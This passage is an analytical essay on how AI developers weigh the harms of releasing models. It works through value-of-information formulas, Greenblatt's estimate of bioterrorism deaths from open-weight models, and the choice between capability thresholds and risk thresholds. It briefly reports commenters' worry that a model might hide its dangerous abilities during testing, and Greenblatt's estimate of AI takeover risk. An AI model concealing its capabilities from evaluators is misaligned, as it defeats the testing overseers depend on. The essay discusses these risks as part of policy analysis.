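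Fernández-Loría and Provost tested their theory on 7,700 partly simulated data sets. They compared models trained on 4,000 records with a built-in bias to models trained on 250 to 4,000 records from simulated experiments without that bias. The biased models often chose at least as well when the bias was moderate and the experiment was small. But when the bias was large enough to hide the average effect completely and both models had 4,000 records, the biased model did as well in only 1.2% of cases.

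A business that makes thousands of similar decisions can test whether a biased model chooses well by running an experiment on some of its customers. A developer has few comparable releases to learn from and cannot test a catastrophe by experiment. The result therefore gives the developer little reason to prefer a biased estimate, but it does give a reason not to reject one merely for being biased if correcting the bias would leave H on the same side of the break-even point.

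### What the argument needs

A developer can safely ignore the size of the harm if it has only two options, the sign is the same for every plausible estimate of the harm, and nobody will need the number later. Of these conditions, release decisions most plausibly meet the second. Many releases are minor updates, or add little to what people can already do with models they have downloaded, so the marginal harm is small on any reasonable estimate. The sign can also be clear in the other direction, for instance if a model without safeguards could reliably guide a novice through making a pandemic virus.

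The most advanced models are less likely to meet this requirement. OpenAI delayed Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, so it could hardly have been sure that the harm was small. The range also has to include unlikely extremes. De Lara and Gossner's theorem implies that even a small chance that H is above 1,000 gives a study some value, though perhaps less than the study costs.

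Release decisions seldom meet the other two requirements. Developers can usually choose among several forms of access, so an estimate that does not affect the choice between full release and none may still affect which form they choose. They also tend to reuse their estimates. Eckles (2022) argues in *Commentary on "Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation"*, a response to Fernández-Loría and Provost, that much of the difference between making decisions and estimating effects comes from how many uses an estimate has. A company may run a test to decide whether to launch a product, then use the same result to decide how many engineers to assign to it.

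The same is true of a harm estimate. Suppose the developer in the running example releases its model and then considers a filter that costs 10 and would halve the harm. The filter prevents an expected harm of 5 if H is 100 and 15 if H is 300, so the developer should buy it only in the second case, even though the release decision was the same for both values.

### Knowing when to stop

Even where a developer needs an estimate, it may not need a precise one. Graves, Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Smaller clinical trials for decision making*, reanalyzed a trial in which 710 heart patients received usual care, with or without text messages encouraging healthier habits. They drew 500 random samples of each size, from 100 to 700 patients. Most samples showed a statistically significant fall in cholesterol only when they included at least 500 patients. But in every sample, even those of 100,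 the economic analysis found that the messages saved money and improved health. This method assumes that the original trial's result was right, and the researchers acknowledge that the trial may have overstated the benefit.

Graves and colleagues also give reasons for collecting more data than the current decision requires. Costs and risks may change, and there may be no second chance to run a trial. A trial may even need to be larger than usual if rare side effects would be very harmful. This last reason applies strongly to AI because the most serious harms are likely to be rare, so a small sample of ordinary use would provide little information about them.

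A developer can therefore start with a rough range that is wide enough to include rare disasters. They need to refine it only if the range includes the break-even point or another decision depends on the figure, and only as far as needed to settle those decisions.

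## The view that the sign depends on the sizes

Even the sign-only view needs a rough estimate of the size of harm, to check that every plausible size falls on the same side of the break-even point. People who hold the second view start from this need for an estimate. The expected net benefit is a weighted sum of benefits and harms, so the signs of its terms alone don't determine whether it is positive.

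In the running example, release brings a benefit of 100 and a 10% chance of harm of size H. The expected net benefit is +50 if H is 500 and −100 if H is 2,000. Release turns out well in nine outcomes out of ten, whatever H is. Anything the developer could say without mentioning size, such as that the harm is unlikely or that most releases like this one go well, is equally true in both cases.

The problem gets worse when a release carries several dangers. Suppose the benefit is still 100, and the expected harm is 60 from cyberattacks and another 60 from fraud. Two teams that each compared one danger with the benefit would both find a surplus of 40 and recommend release, but the total harm is 120, which exceeds the benefit by 20. Teams using ratings such as "low" and "very low" would not discover this, because they could not add the ratings together.

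### What it is worth to learn the severity

Suppose the developer thinks H is equally likely to be 500 or 2,000. The average is 1,250, so the expected net benefit of releasing is −25, and the developer withholds the model and gets 0. Now suppose it can first find out which figure is right, perhaps by studying how far the damage would spread and how quickly victims could recover. Half the time it learns that H is 500 and releases the model, for an expected gain of 50. The other half it learns that H is 2,000 and withholds the model. Its average gain rises from 0 to 25, a quarter of the benefit of the release, even though the study does not change the 10% chance that the harm will occur.

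| What the developer learns before choosing | Average result | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – |
| How severe the harm would be | 25 | 25 |
| Whether the harm will occur | 90 | 90 |
| Both | 90 | 90 |

If a developer knew whether the harm would occur, learning its severity would not improve the release decision, because a harm of either 500 or 2,000 exceeds the benefit of 100.

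An imperfect study can still be useful. If it identifies the right figure 80% of the time, a finding of 500 leaves a 20% chance that H is really 2,000. The expected net benefit of releasing after that finding is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100, or 20. The developer gets this finding half the time, so the study is worth 10. If its accuracy is two thirds or less, the study is worth nothing, because no finding would make release better than withholding. The second view therefore requires estimates of some minimum quality, and this example doesn't establish whether anyone can produce them for AI.

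The sum also depends on the average severity, which can be very different from the most likely severity. If H has a 99% chance of being 200 and a 1% chance of being 100,000, the average is about 1,200 and the developer should withhold the model. If it used the most likely figure, 200, it would release the model and expect a gain of 80.

For this one decision, the developer needed to know only whether H was above or below 1,000, as a defender of the sign-only view could reply. A study that answered only that question would also be worth 25. But the developer needs the size of the benefit and the probability of the harm to calculate the threshold of 1,000. If the chance of harm were 2% instead of 10%, the break-even point would be 5,000 and release would be right at either severity.

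### A formula for two options

Most harms could take many sizes, and decision analysts have a formula for a common simplified case. Withholding is worth 0. The net benefit of releasing is uncertain and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. The mean is the developer's current best estimate, and the standard deviation measures how far the true figure is likely to be from it. The value of perfect information, which is the most the developer should pay to learn the true figure before choosing, is

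s × [φ(m/s) − (|m|/s) × Φ(−|m|/s)]

Here |m| is the absolute value of m, so |m|/s is the distance from the break-even point in standard deviations. The function φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, about 0.40 at the center. Φ(x) is again the share of the curve below x, so Φ(−|m|/s) is the chance that the option that looks better now is actually worse.

The formula gives the value of the information as the difference between a developer's average outcome with it and without it. A developer who will learn the true figure gets that figure if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One who won't learn it gets m if m is positive and 0 otherwise. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, credits the result to Schlaifer (1959) and examines how much of this value remains when the information is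 imperfect. If a study's findings have a correlation of ρ with the truth, the same formula applies with ρs in place of s.

| Distance from break-even, in standard deviations | Chance that the current choice is wrong | Value of perfect information | Value of a study with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40s | 0.20s |
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.20s | 0.042s |
| 1 | 16% | 0.083s | 0.0042s |
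| 2 | 2% | 0.0085s | less than 0.00001s |

Information is most valuable when the developer is indifferent between the options. It helps only by reversing a choice, and at the break-even point half of all possible findings favor each option. Farther away, reversals are rarer and each brings a smaller benefit, because the true figure is usually only just past the break-even point. The value of information therefore falls faster than the chance of error, as it did in the streptokinase trials. Without assuming a normal distribution, De Lara and Gossner similarly conclude that even a little information can be valuable to someone who is undecided, because it can settle the choice.

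Imperfect information loses its value even faster. In Bickel's example, an oil company expects a well to earn $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information about the well would be worth $3.96 million. The company can buy a seismic survey for $2 million whose results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value. The survey is worth only about $0.8 million, or $1.26 million after allowing for the company's aversion to risk, both less than its price. It would be worth half as much as perfect information only if the company were indifferent about drilling. AI developers' estimates of harm are mostly rough, so developers should expect them to help in close decisions and to be nearly worthless in clear ones.

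The formula gives only a rough estimate of the value of learning severity. When H was equally likely to be 500 or 2,000, the expected net benefit had a mean of −25 and a standard deviation of 75, and learning H was worth 25. If H follows a normal distribution with the same mean and spread, the formula gives 19, but that distribution includes a 5% chance of negative harm, which makes no sense. A lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a long upper tail, gives about 14.

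Because s multiplies the whole expression, further study can be worthwhile even when a developer is confident of the sign. Suppose a developer expects a release to bring a net benefit of $20 billion, with a standard deviation of $10 billion. It can be 98% sure that releasing is right, and perfect information would still be worth $85 million. If the stakes were a thousandth as large, perfect information would be worth $85,000 at the same level of confidence. The developer therefore needs a rough idea of the sizes involved to decide whether to stop estimating.

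### Greenblatt's estimate for open-weight models

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to estimate much of this sum for a real type of release. Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher who worries most about humans losing control of very powerful AI. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and other weapons. Greenblatt expected other companies to have such models soon, if they did not already, and asked whether publishing the weights of one would do more harm than good.

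COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thinks that open-weight models of this kind would raise the chance of such pandemics by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". The result is about 100,000 additional expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and the closed ones have good safeguards.

The stated inputs, a 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths, give an expected 30,000 deaths, less than a third of the stated 100,000. To reach 100,000, the yearly chance would have to rise by about 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. Greenblatt says that the harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare extreme events account for much of the average, and that an early attack could inspire others. These effects might make up the difference, but the post includes no estimate of how much each contributes.

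Greenblatt then values each death at $1 million to $10 million, including the wider economic damage of a pandemic, and gets $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world's economic output. To justify release, open weights would have to bring at least this much more benefit than offering the same model through the developer's servers. Greenblatt doubts that they would, so on these effects alone the expected net benefit is negative. With 30,000 deaths instead of 100,000, the extra benefit required would fall to $30 billion to $300 billion a year.

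But Greenblatt concludes that release is probably beneficial overall because of its effect on later and larger risks. Greenblatt puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI, through takeover and other causes, to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model freely, study it without its safeguards and examine its internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these effects probably save more lives than the added bioterrorism would take, but gives no figure for them and says that a full justification would depend on "tricky quantitative questions".

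### The input that decides the sign

Greenblatt's figures are enough to work out how large the missing benefit has to be. Suppose AI is expected to kill 20% of 8.2 billion people, or about 1.6 billion. To offset 100,000 deaths, a release has to reduce that toll by about 1 part in 16,000 for each year the added bioterrorism lasts. The table repeats the calculation for people less worried about later risks, and for the lower death toll of 30,000.

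| Expected share of humanity killed by later AI | Reduction needed to offset 30,000 deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 55,000 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 2% | 1 in 5,500 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 0.2% | 1 in 550 | 1 in 160 |

At 20%, the necessary reduction is so small that the missing factor of three in the death estimate hardly matters. The sign of the sum depends mainly on whether open weights reduce or increase the later risk, which nobody has measured. Greenblatt mentions that they could increase it by helping outsiders make AI more capable. An increase of 1 part in 16,000 would double the expected deaths from release instead of canceling them. A developer who accepted Greenblatt's view of later risks would therefore learn more by studying the effect of open weights on those risks than by refining the estimate of pandemic deaths.

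This gives the sign-only view some support, since the most useful thing to learn is whether one number is above or below zero. But choosing which effect to study requires a rough idea of the effects' sizes. Someone who knew only that a release would cause some deaths now and might prevent some later could not tell which uncertainty matters most.

Greenblatt names several developments that would weaken or reverse the case for open weights. If governments and companies were likely to handle later risks competently, open weights would have less risk to reduce. If companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, open weights would add much less. Greenblatt also thinks publishing weights will probably do net harm once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps 1.5 times, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

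The estimate of deaths is more useful for choosing safeguards. Greenblatt suggests that removing virology data from a model's training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though a determined group could put the data back. Halving an expected 100,000 deaths a year would save 50,000 lives, worth $50 billion to $500 billion at the values Greenblatt puts on a life. Filtering is worthwhile whether or not the release is, unless the missing data would seriously hold back safety research. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA might remove most of the risk at this level of ability.

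Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases, because many people would die and the benefit is uncertain. Greenblatt also advises people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against them. A company that went ahead would still be taking "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body made the decision.

### Objections to the estimate

The objection that most affects the result is that releasing large models may do little for safety research. A commenter on Greenblatt's post had looked for safety research using the weights of R1 and V3, two large models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found very little. Researchers mostly used much smaller models. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit, at least until small models can also help with weapons. Someone replied that researchers would use larger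 models over time, but that there was a substantial chance further open releases would hardly matter and some chance they would be very important. On Greenblatt's figures, a 10% chance of reducing the later risk by 1 part in 1,600, with no effect otherwise, would be enough to offset the 100,000 deaths.

Other commenters gave reasons to think open weights would increase the later risk. North Korea probably could not build a leading model but might retrain a published one for dangerous uses. A wave of bioterrorism might leave governments less able to make good decisions about AI when they most need to. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during testing, and its developer might then publish the weights without knowing what it could do. None of these commenters estimated the size of the effect either, but at 1 part in 16,000 even a small effect could reverse the conclusion.

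Readers also disputed the number of deaths, some suggesting it was too low and others too high. One thought a 0.1% increase in the chance of a pandemic was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but said a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such low probabilities. In a comment on another copy of the post, Vasco Grilo used the record since 1900 to estimate expected deaths from epidemics at 2.36 million a year. An extra 100,000 would be an increase of about 4%, and Grilo had little idea whether that was too high or too low.

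One reader objected that the argument for keeping weights closed is suspiciously convenient for AI companies and for employees who own shares in them. This is a reason to want estimates from people without a financial stake, though the objection applies less to Greenblatt, who concludes that publishing the weights is probably beneficial.

Scott Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, but for different reasons. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander observes that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero. Alexander argues that AI would make attacks twice as deadly before it made them a thousand times as deadly, so a small attack would probably come first and lead governments to ban open weights. Alexander also gives a counterargument, that bioterrorism is so rare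 and AI progress so fast that a small attack might not come in time to serve as a warning.

The median is a poor guide to this risk, because almost all of the expected deaths come from the rare attack that starts a pandemic. Alexander's argument about warnings is stronger, since a timely ban would make the worst outcomes less likely. But a ban would work mainly on models that nobody had yet published.

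### Two other estimates of the same danger

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) makes a more detailed estimate for a narrower danger, an epidemic started by one person or a very small group. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and that AI also helps them plan an attack. The model multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could make the virus, the share who would get through the practical obstacles and the share who would try. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an attack starts an epidemic and by the number of deaths that would follow.

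In Righetti's central estimate, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. The increase in probability is several times larger than Greenblatt's, but the increase in deaths is only about an eighth as large, mainly because Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and Greenblatt assumes 30 million or more. At about $8.75 million a life, the 12,000 additional deaths come to roughly $100 billion. This matches the bottom of Greenblatt's range because Greenblatt's lower figure values each life at only $1 million.

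The average death toll depends heavily on how an analyst treats the largest epidemics. The sources that Righetti consulted mostly imply averages of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths. Without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The uncertainty about expected deaths is also skewed upward. Righetti's figure of 14,000 is the median of a set of simulations, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the simulated values roughly follow a lognormal distribution, their average is nearly 60,000. A developer would need the average, rather than the median, to work out whether the expected net benefit is positive or negative.

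The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates the probability of a large epidemic but not the total deaths. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 reached that level on the institute's chosen test by April 2025, years before most participants expected. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters in a later exercise lowered their forecasts slightly after seeing a randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory.

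The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about a world in which AI lets half of non-experts make influenza. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 1.25%, but at only 0.4% if companies kept weights closed and protected their models against misuse, and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The difference of 0.85 percentage points amounts to about 21,000 expected deaths a year at Righetti's 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, and 255,000 at Greenblatt's 30 million. Greenblatt's figure is probably too high here, since many such epidemics would be far smaller than COVID-19. Still, people who agree about the probabilities could differ by a factor of twelve on the expected harm.

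### Telling the public how many deaths to expect

Greenblatt has also called on companies to acknowledge the deaths they expect their releases to cause. In mid-2025 Greenblatt thought that several models already on sale might be able to help amateurs make biological weapons, and put the chance at about 35% for o3. The companies had released these models without the safeguards that their frameworks require for such abilities. Greenblatt argued that they should have stated their uncertainty, preferably in numbers, and let independent experts review their decisions and publish the conclusions. If a company believed that the benefits of a release outweighed the deaths, it should have said how many deaths it expected and why the release was still justified.

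A number would make "we cannot rule it out" much easier to evaluate. Suppose an open-weight model has a 35% chance of having the dangerous ability, and that ability would cause 100,000 deaths a year. The expected toll is 35,000 deaths a year, which the company would have to weigh against the benefits of release.

Readers objected that a company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve such a statement, even if the release was clearly beneficial. They also warned that announcing that a model can help make weapons might encourage people to try, including some who were just curious. One reader suggested that companies report to an independent body, which would decide what to make public. That body could challenge a company's figures without advertising the danger, but the people exposed to the risk would have to trust its judgment.

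A published death toll would also leave out the benefits of release. A company could announce 35,000 expected deaths and then assert, as Greenblatt does for open weights, that unmeasured benefits outweigh them. Publishing the break-even point as well would be more informative. With a later toll of 1.6 billion, for example, the company would have to argue that its release would reduce that toll by at least 1 part in 47,000 a year, which others could dispute.

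## The view that fixed thresholds should decide

Greenblatt's and Righetti's estimates of how many deaths AI could add through bioterrorism differ by a factor of eight. On the third view, developers should not base release decisions on numbers this uncertain. They should decide in advance which abilities are too dangerous to release without particular safeguards, and then test whether the model has those abilities.

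Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung made a qualified case for letting fixed thresholds decide in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm society cares about. But they think risk is much harder to evaluate reliably than capabilities. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

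### From a limit on risk to a test of ability

A company defines a risk threshold by choosing a type of harm, a period and a limit. It might decide that no release may raise the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The company then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from an AI model's abilities to the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios, because it is hard to list every route for such a general technology. In an invented example, 20 people a year try to start an epidemic. Of these, 5% could overcome every obstacle except the laboratory work, 1% of those could also do the laboratory work with existing tools, and 10% of completed attacks would start an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic is 20 × 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

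Finally, the company works out which level of ability would break the limit. Each extra percentage point in the share of people who can do the laboratory work adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance, so the share can rise from 1% to 3%. The company might then set this capability threshold: "If more than 3% of novices can complete the laboratory work with the model's help, the model needs additional safeguards." A filter that stopped three quarters of attackers from getting this help would raise the acceptable share to 9%.

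Staff who test a new model now have to measure only how many novices succeed. The threshold still depends on the estimate of harm, and would be 2% if 40 people a year tried and 5% if ten did. But the company makes that estimate before any particular release depends on it. US nuclear regulators use risk limits in a similar way, to help decide which general safety requirements power plants must meet.

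Koessler and colleagues thought that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance if malicious people cannot get access to the model. It can also make thresholds inconsistent. A company might unknowingly set its cyber threshold at an expected harm of ten deaths a year and its biological threshold at 1,000.

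Under the recommendation, a company might still keep a capability threshold that seems too lenient given its risk estimates, because the capability is very beneficial or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. Risk thresholds can also inform a release decision directly. A company that exceeds one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Koessler and colleagues would give risk estimates a larger role if they became more reliable. To improve reliability, they want companies and regulators to develop better methods, practice making estimates, and collect data on near misses and small-scale harm. Estimating risk is difficult partly because companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. Koessler and colleagues do not specify how accurate estimates would have to become.

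Schuett later led the survey of 166 experts described earlier, in which respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Respondents supported using risk thresholds to inform release decisions (1.22) more than using them to set capability thresholds (0.56), although the second use is the main one in the 2024 recommendation. On average, respondents were neutral (0) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on release. Respondents from companies were also neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly favored it (0.70).

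The industry's position is close to the 2024 recommendation. In a February 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" between compute and risk thresholds. But in most frameworks, a capability threshold determines only part of the decision. The Forum explained in June 2025 that once a model crosses a threshold, the developer must weigh the test results together with how well its safeguards are expected to work and society's ability to cope.

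In the example, if the model helps 2% of novices succeed, the company can release it on the test result alone. If it helps 6%, the company has to find out whether its filter stops three quarters of attackers, which means estimating most of the risk again, this time with a release pending.

### Whether outsiders can check the result

One argument for capability thresholds is that outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test. They can run the same trial with novices and see whether more than 3% succeed. Nobody can check an estimated 0.3% yearly chance of an epidemic this way, since even if the estimate were right, there would be a 74% chance of no epidemic in a century. Of the 98 statements put to experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the one with the most agreement (1.56) was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds.

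However, outsiders can repeat a test without learning whether it measures the danger well. The respondents agreed that capability thresholds are hard to apply because tests have limitations (1.21), and they agreed about as strongly that risk thresholds are hard to apply because reliable estimation methods are lacking (1.23). People from companies were less worried about the tests (0.67) than everyone else (1.45). These ratings show how widely experts recognize each problem, but not which method produces larger errors.

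A model can fail a test because the testers did not draw out its full ability, and it may improve after the test through better tools or further training. The EU's code of practice requires a safety margin to allow for both. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that companies often leave such margins out. It also finds that some companies treat a capability threshold as a point at which to stop, while others attach specific safeguards to each threshold. So an outsider who confirms that two companies' models are below their thresholds cannot conclude that the models are equally safe.

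A capability test also leaves out everything about the world that affects the risk. If the number of people attempting attacks doubled from 20 to 40, the right threshold in the example would fall from 3% to 2%, even though no model had changed. Ziosi and colleagues add that frameworks mostly assess dangers one at a time, with no explicit rule for combining them. A model just below every threshold would pass, even if the dangers together outweighed its benefits.

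### Commitments made before a release is pending

Holden Karnofsky gave another reason for fixed thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or development if necessary to do so. Karnofsky presented these commitments as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. People who disagree about when a dangerous ability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does.

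When a model is ready for release, its developer has already spent the money to build it and may have customers waiting. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies then have strong incentives to argue that whatever risk they found is acceptable. In the running example, the expected net benefit is −50 if H, the size of the harm, is 1,500. A team that persuaded itself that H was 900 would get +10 and release the model. If the company had publicly promised a year earlier to withhold any model with the ability in question, it would have to break that promise openly to release this one.

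But a company can change a threshold it set for itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up its unconditional commitment to delay. Karnofsky had anticipated some of this pressure and suggested that early voluntary commitments include escape clauses, in case a less careful competitor was close to building more capable models. Several companies adopted similar terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's framework as of June 2025 allowed the company's adoption of its own protocols to depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

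A developer can also weaken a threshold without changing its wording, by changing the baseline it compares the model with. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, with a moving one that includes whatever other developers have released since. A moving baseline allows "risk creep", in which each release adds too little risk to cross the threshold but the total keeps growing. If ten releases in a row each raised a risk by 5%, the risk would be 63% higher. A fixed baseline would reveal this growth, but a developer that kept to it could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

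*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI showing what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met all of these conditions, and that companies should therefore pause. But people in 2020 may have been wrong about which behaviors would be dangerous by themselves. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company dropped a threshold because it learned something or because the threshold became inconvenient. The company's reasons are more credible if it gives them before it has a model that would cross the threshold, or if someone without a stake approves the change.

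Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 to work on its policy, no longer thinks companies should promise to pause unilaterally. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting the company to build much stronger protections against people using its models to make weapons, a demanding but achievable goal. But the next requirements might have meant pausing for years. Karnofsky thinks this prospect damaged the company's risk assessments, because staff would constantly have had to argue that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient.

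### Shading an estimate or a test

People who prefer capability thresholds also worry that a developer will understate its risk estimates to stay under a limit. An estimate of expected harm is usually a product of several uncertain factors, so small changes to each one compound. If a company reduces five factors by 20% each, which might look reasonable for any one of them, the product falls by two thirds, and an expected harm of 150 becomes 49. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues strongly agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds (1.44).

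They agreed even more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54), but this applies to every type of threshold. Even with a capability test, a company can put less effort into drawing out the ability or choose a threshold that its next model is unlikely to reach. It can also dispute whether a result meets the threshold. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

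Koessler and colleagues suggest several protections for risk estimates. Regulators could check a company's figures or produce their own, and companies could be required to use outside assessors. A company could also split an estimate among several people. For a biological attack, one person might judge how much AI helps with planning, another with acquiring the agent, and a third with releasing it. Someone who sees only one factor cannot easily tell how low it would have to be for the model to pass.

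Whether a test or an estimate leads to better decisions depends on how accurate each is and how much shading occurs. Suppose again that H is equally likely to be 500 or 2,000, so releasing the model brings an expected gain of 50 in the first case and an expected loss of 100 in the second. The table compares three invented methods of deciding.

| Method | Chance of release if H is 500 | Chance of release if H is 2,000 | Average result |
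|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test, right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | +10 |
| Honest estimate, right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | +17.5 |
| Shaded estimate | 100% | 40% | +5 |

The honest estimate does best, but the shaded one does worse than the test. With these figures, the test is better than a shaded estimate that lets through more than 30% of the models the developer should withhold. If honest estimates were less accurate than the test, as Koessler and colleagues believed in 2024, the test would be better even without shading.

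### The conflict with expected utility

A fixed limit can lead to inconsistent choices even when everyone applies it honestly. Engineers call upper limits on the risk that a project may pose "risk acceptance criteria". Abrahamsen and Aven (2008), in *On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making*, show that using such limits may violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, people should choose the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. Under the axiom, a person who prefers one option to another should still prefer it if both are combined with the same chance of the same third outcome.

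Suppose a developer chooses the most beneficial option with at most a 1% chance of catastrophe. A full release would have a benefit of 100 and a 2% chance of catastrophe. A limited release would have a benefit of 20 and no risk. The developer chooses the limited release.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a court will ban both releases next month, and the developer has to choose its plan today. The full release now has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so it meets the limit, and its average benefit is 50, compared with 10 for the limited release. The developer switches to the full release, although the court case affects both options equally. If the court then allows the releases, the chance of catastrophe returns to 2% and the plan breaks the developer's own rule.

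A developer that compared expected net benefits would not switch. It would prefer the full release whenever 100 − 0.02H is greater than 20, that is, whenever H is below 4,000. The pending court case halves both sides of the comparison, so the break-even point is still 4,000.

Abrahamsen and Aven also examined rank-dependent utility theory, a variant that lets people give extra weight to the worst outcomes. The inconsistency is smaller under that theory but does not disappear. A developer therefore cannot fully justify a fixed risk limit by saying that it is especially averse to disasters.

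A strict capability threshold avoids this problem because it does not depend on a probability. The court case would not change what the model can do. But a developer that never released a model with a certain ability would be acting as if the danger outweighed any possible benefit, however unlikely the harm. Someone who doubts that companies will estimate harm honestly might still accept this drawback to get a rule that is harder to manipulate.

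### Who should set the limits

Norwegian regulations require offshore oil and gas operators to set their own risk acceptance criteria for major accidents and environmental damage. The reasoning is that an operator is fully responsible for finding and controlling its own hazards. In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) use expected utility theory to argue that if such criteria are used at all, the authorities should set them, because criteria set by industry would not generally serve society's interests.

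In the running example, suppose a developer receives half the benefit of a release, or 50, and would pay for a tenth of any harm. Its expected gain is 50 − 0.01H, which stays positive until H reaches 5,000. Society breaks even at 1,000. A developer that honestly set a limit to suit its own interests would therefore accept harms up to five times society's break-even point.

Like the Norwegian operators, AI companies mostly write their own thresholds. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43). They mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and affected people (1.08). Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator sets the limit instead of the companies. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators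 the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, but warn that checking companies' compliance would take a lot of effort and expertise.

Norway's experience also raises the question of whether fixed limits improve safety. Its offshore industry had used them for more than 20 years by 2005. In *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, Aven and Vinnem (2005) report that people in the industry commonly thought a risk analysis could not be meaningful without such limits. They disagree and describe a system with no preset limits, in which companies choose safety measures by their cost-effectiveness in a broad sense. *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* goes further and treats as a myth the idea that such limits contribute to a high standard of safety.

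A fixed limit can weaken safety because an operator that meets it has no further reason to improve. If the limit is a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident and a platform is at 0.9 in 10,000, the operator can ignore a cheap measure that would halve the risk. To address this, British regulators also require companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Norway applies this principle too, but Aven and Vinnem report that fixed limits played a more active role there than in Britain. Their argument concerns how companies should make decisions and does not show that Norway's limits led to more accidents.

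Britain's nuclear regulator combines the two approaches. According to Koessler and colleagues, it considers a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues favored a similar rule for AI, in which developers facing a risk between two such limits would add safeguards unless the costs were grossly disproportionate to the benefits (0.90). A developer following this rule would need to estimate how much harm each safeguard prevents, even if fixed limits decided the clearest cases.

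## The view that thresholds should be limits on expected harm

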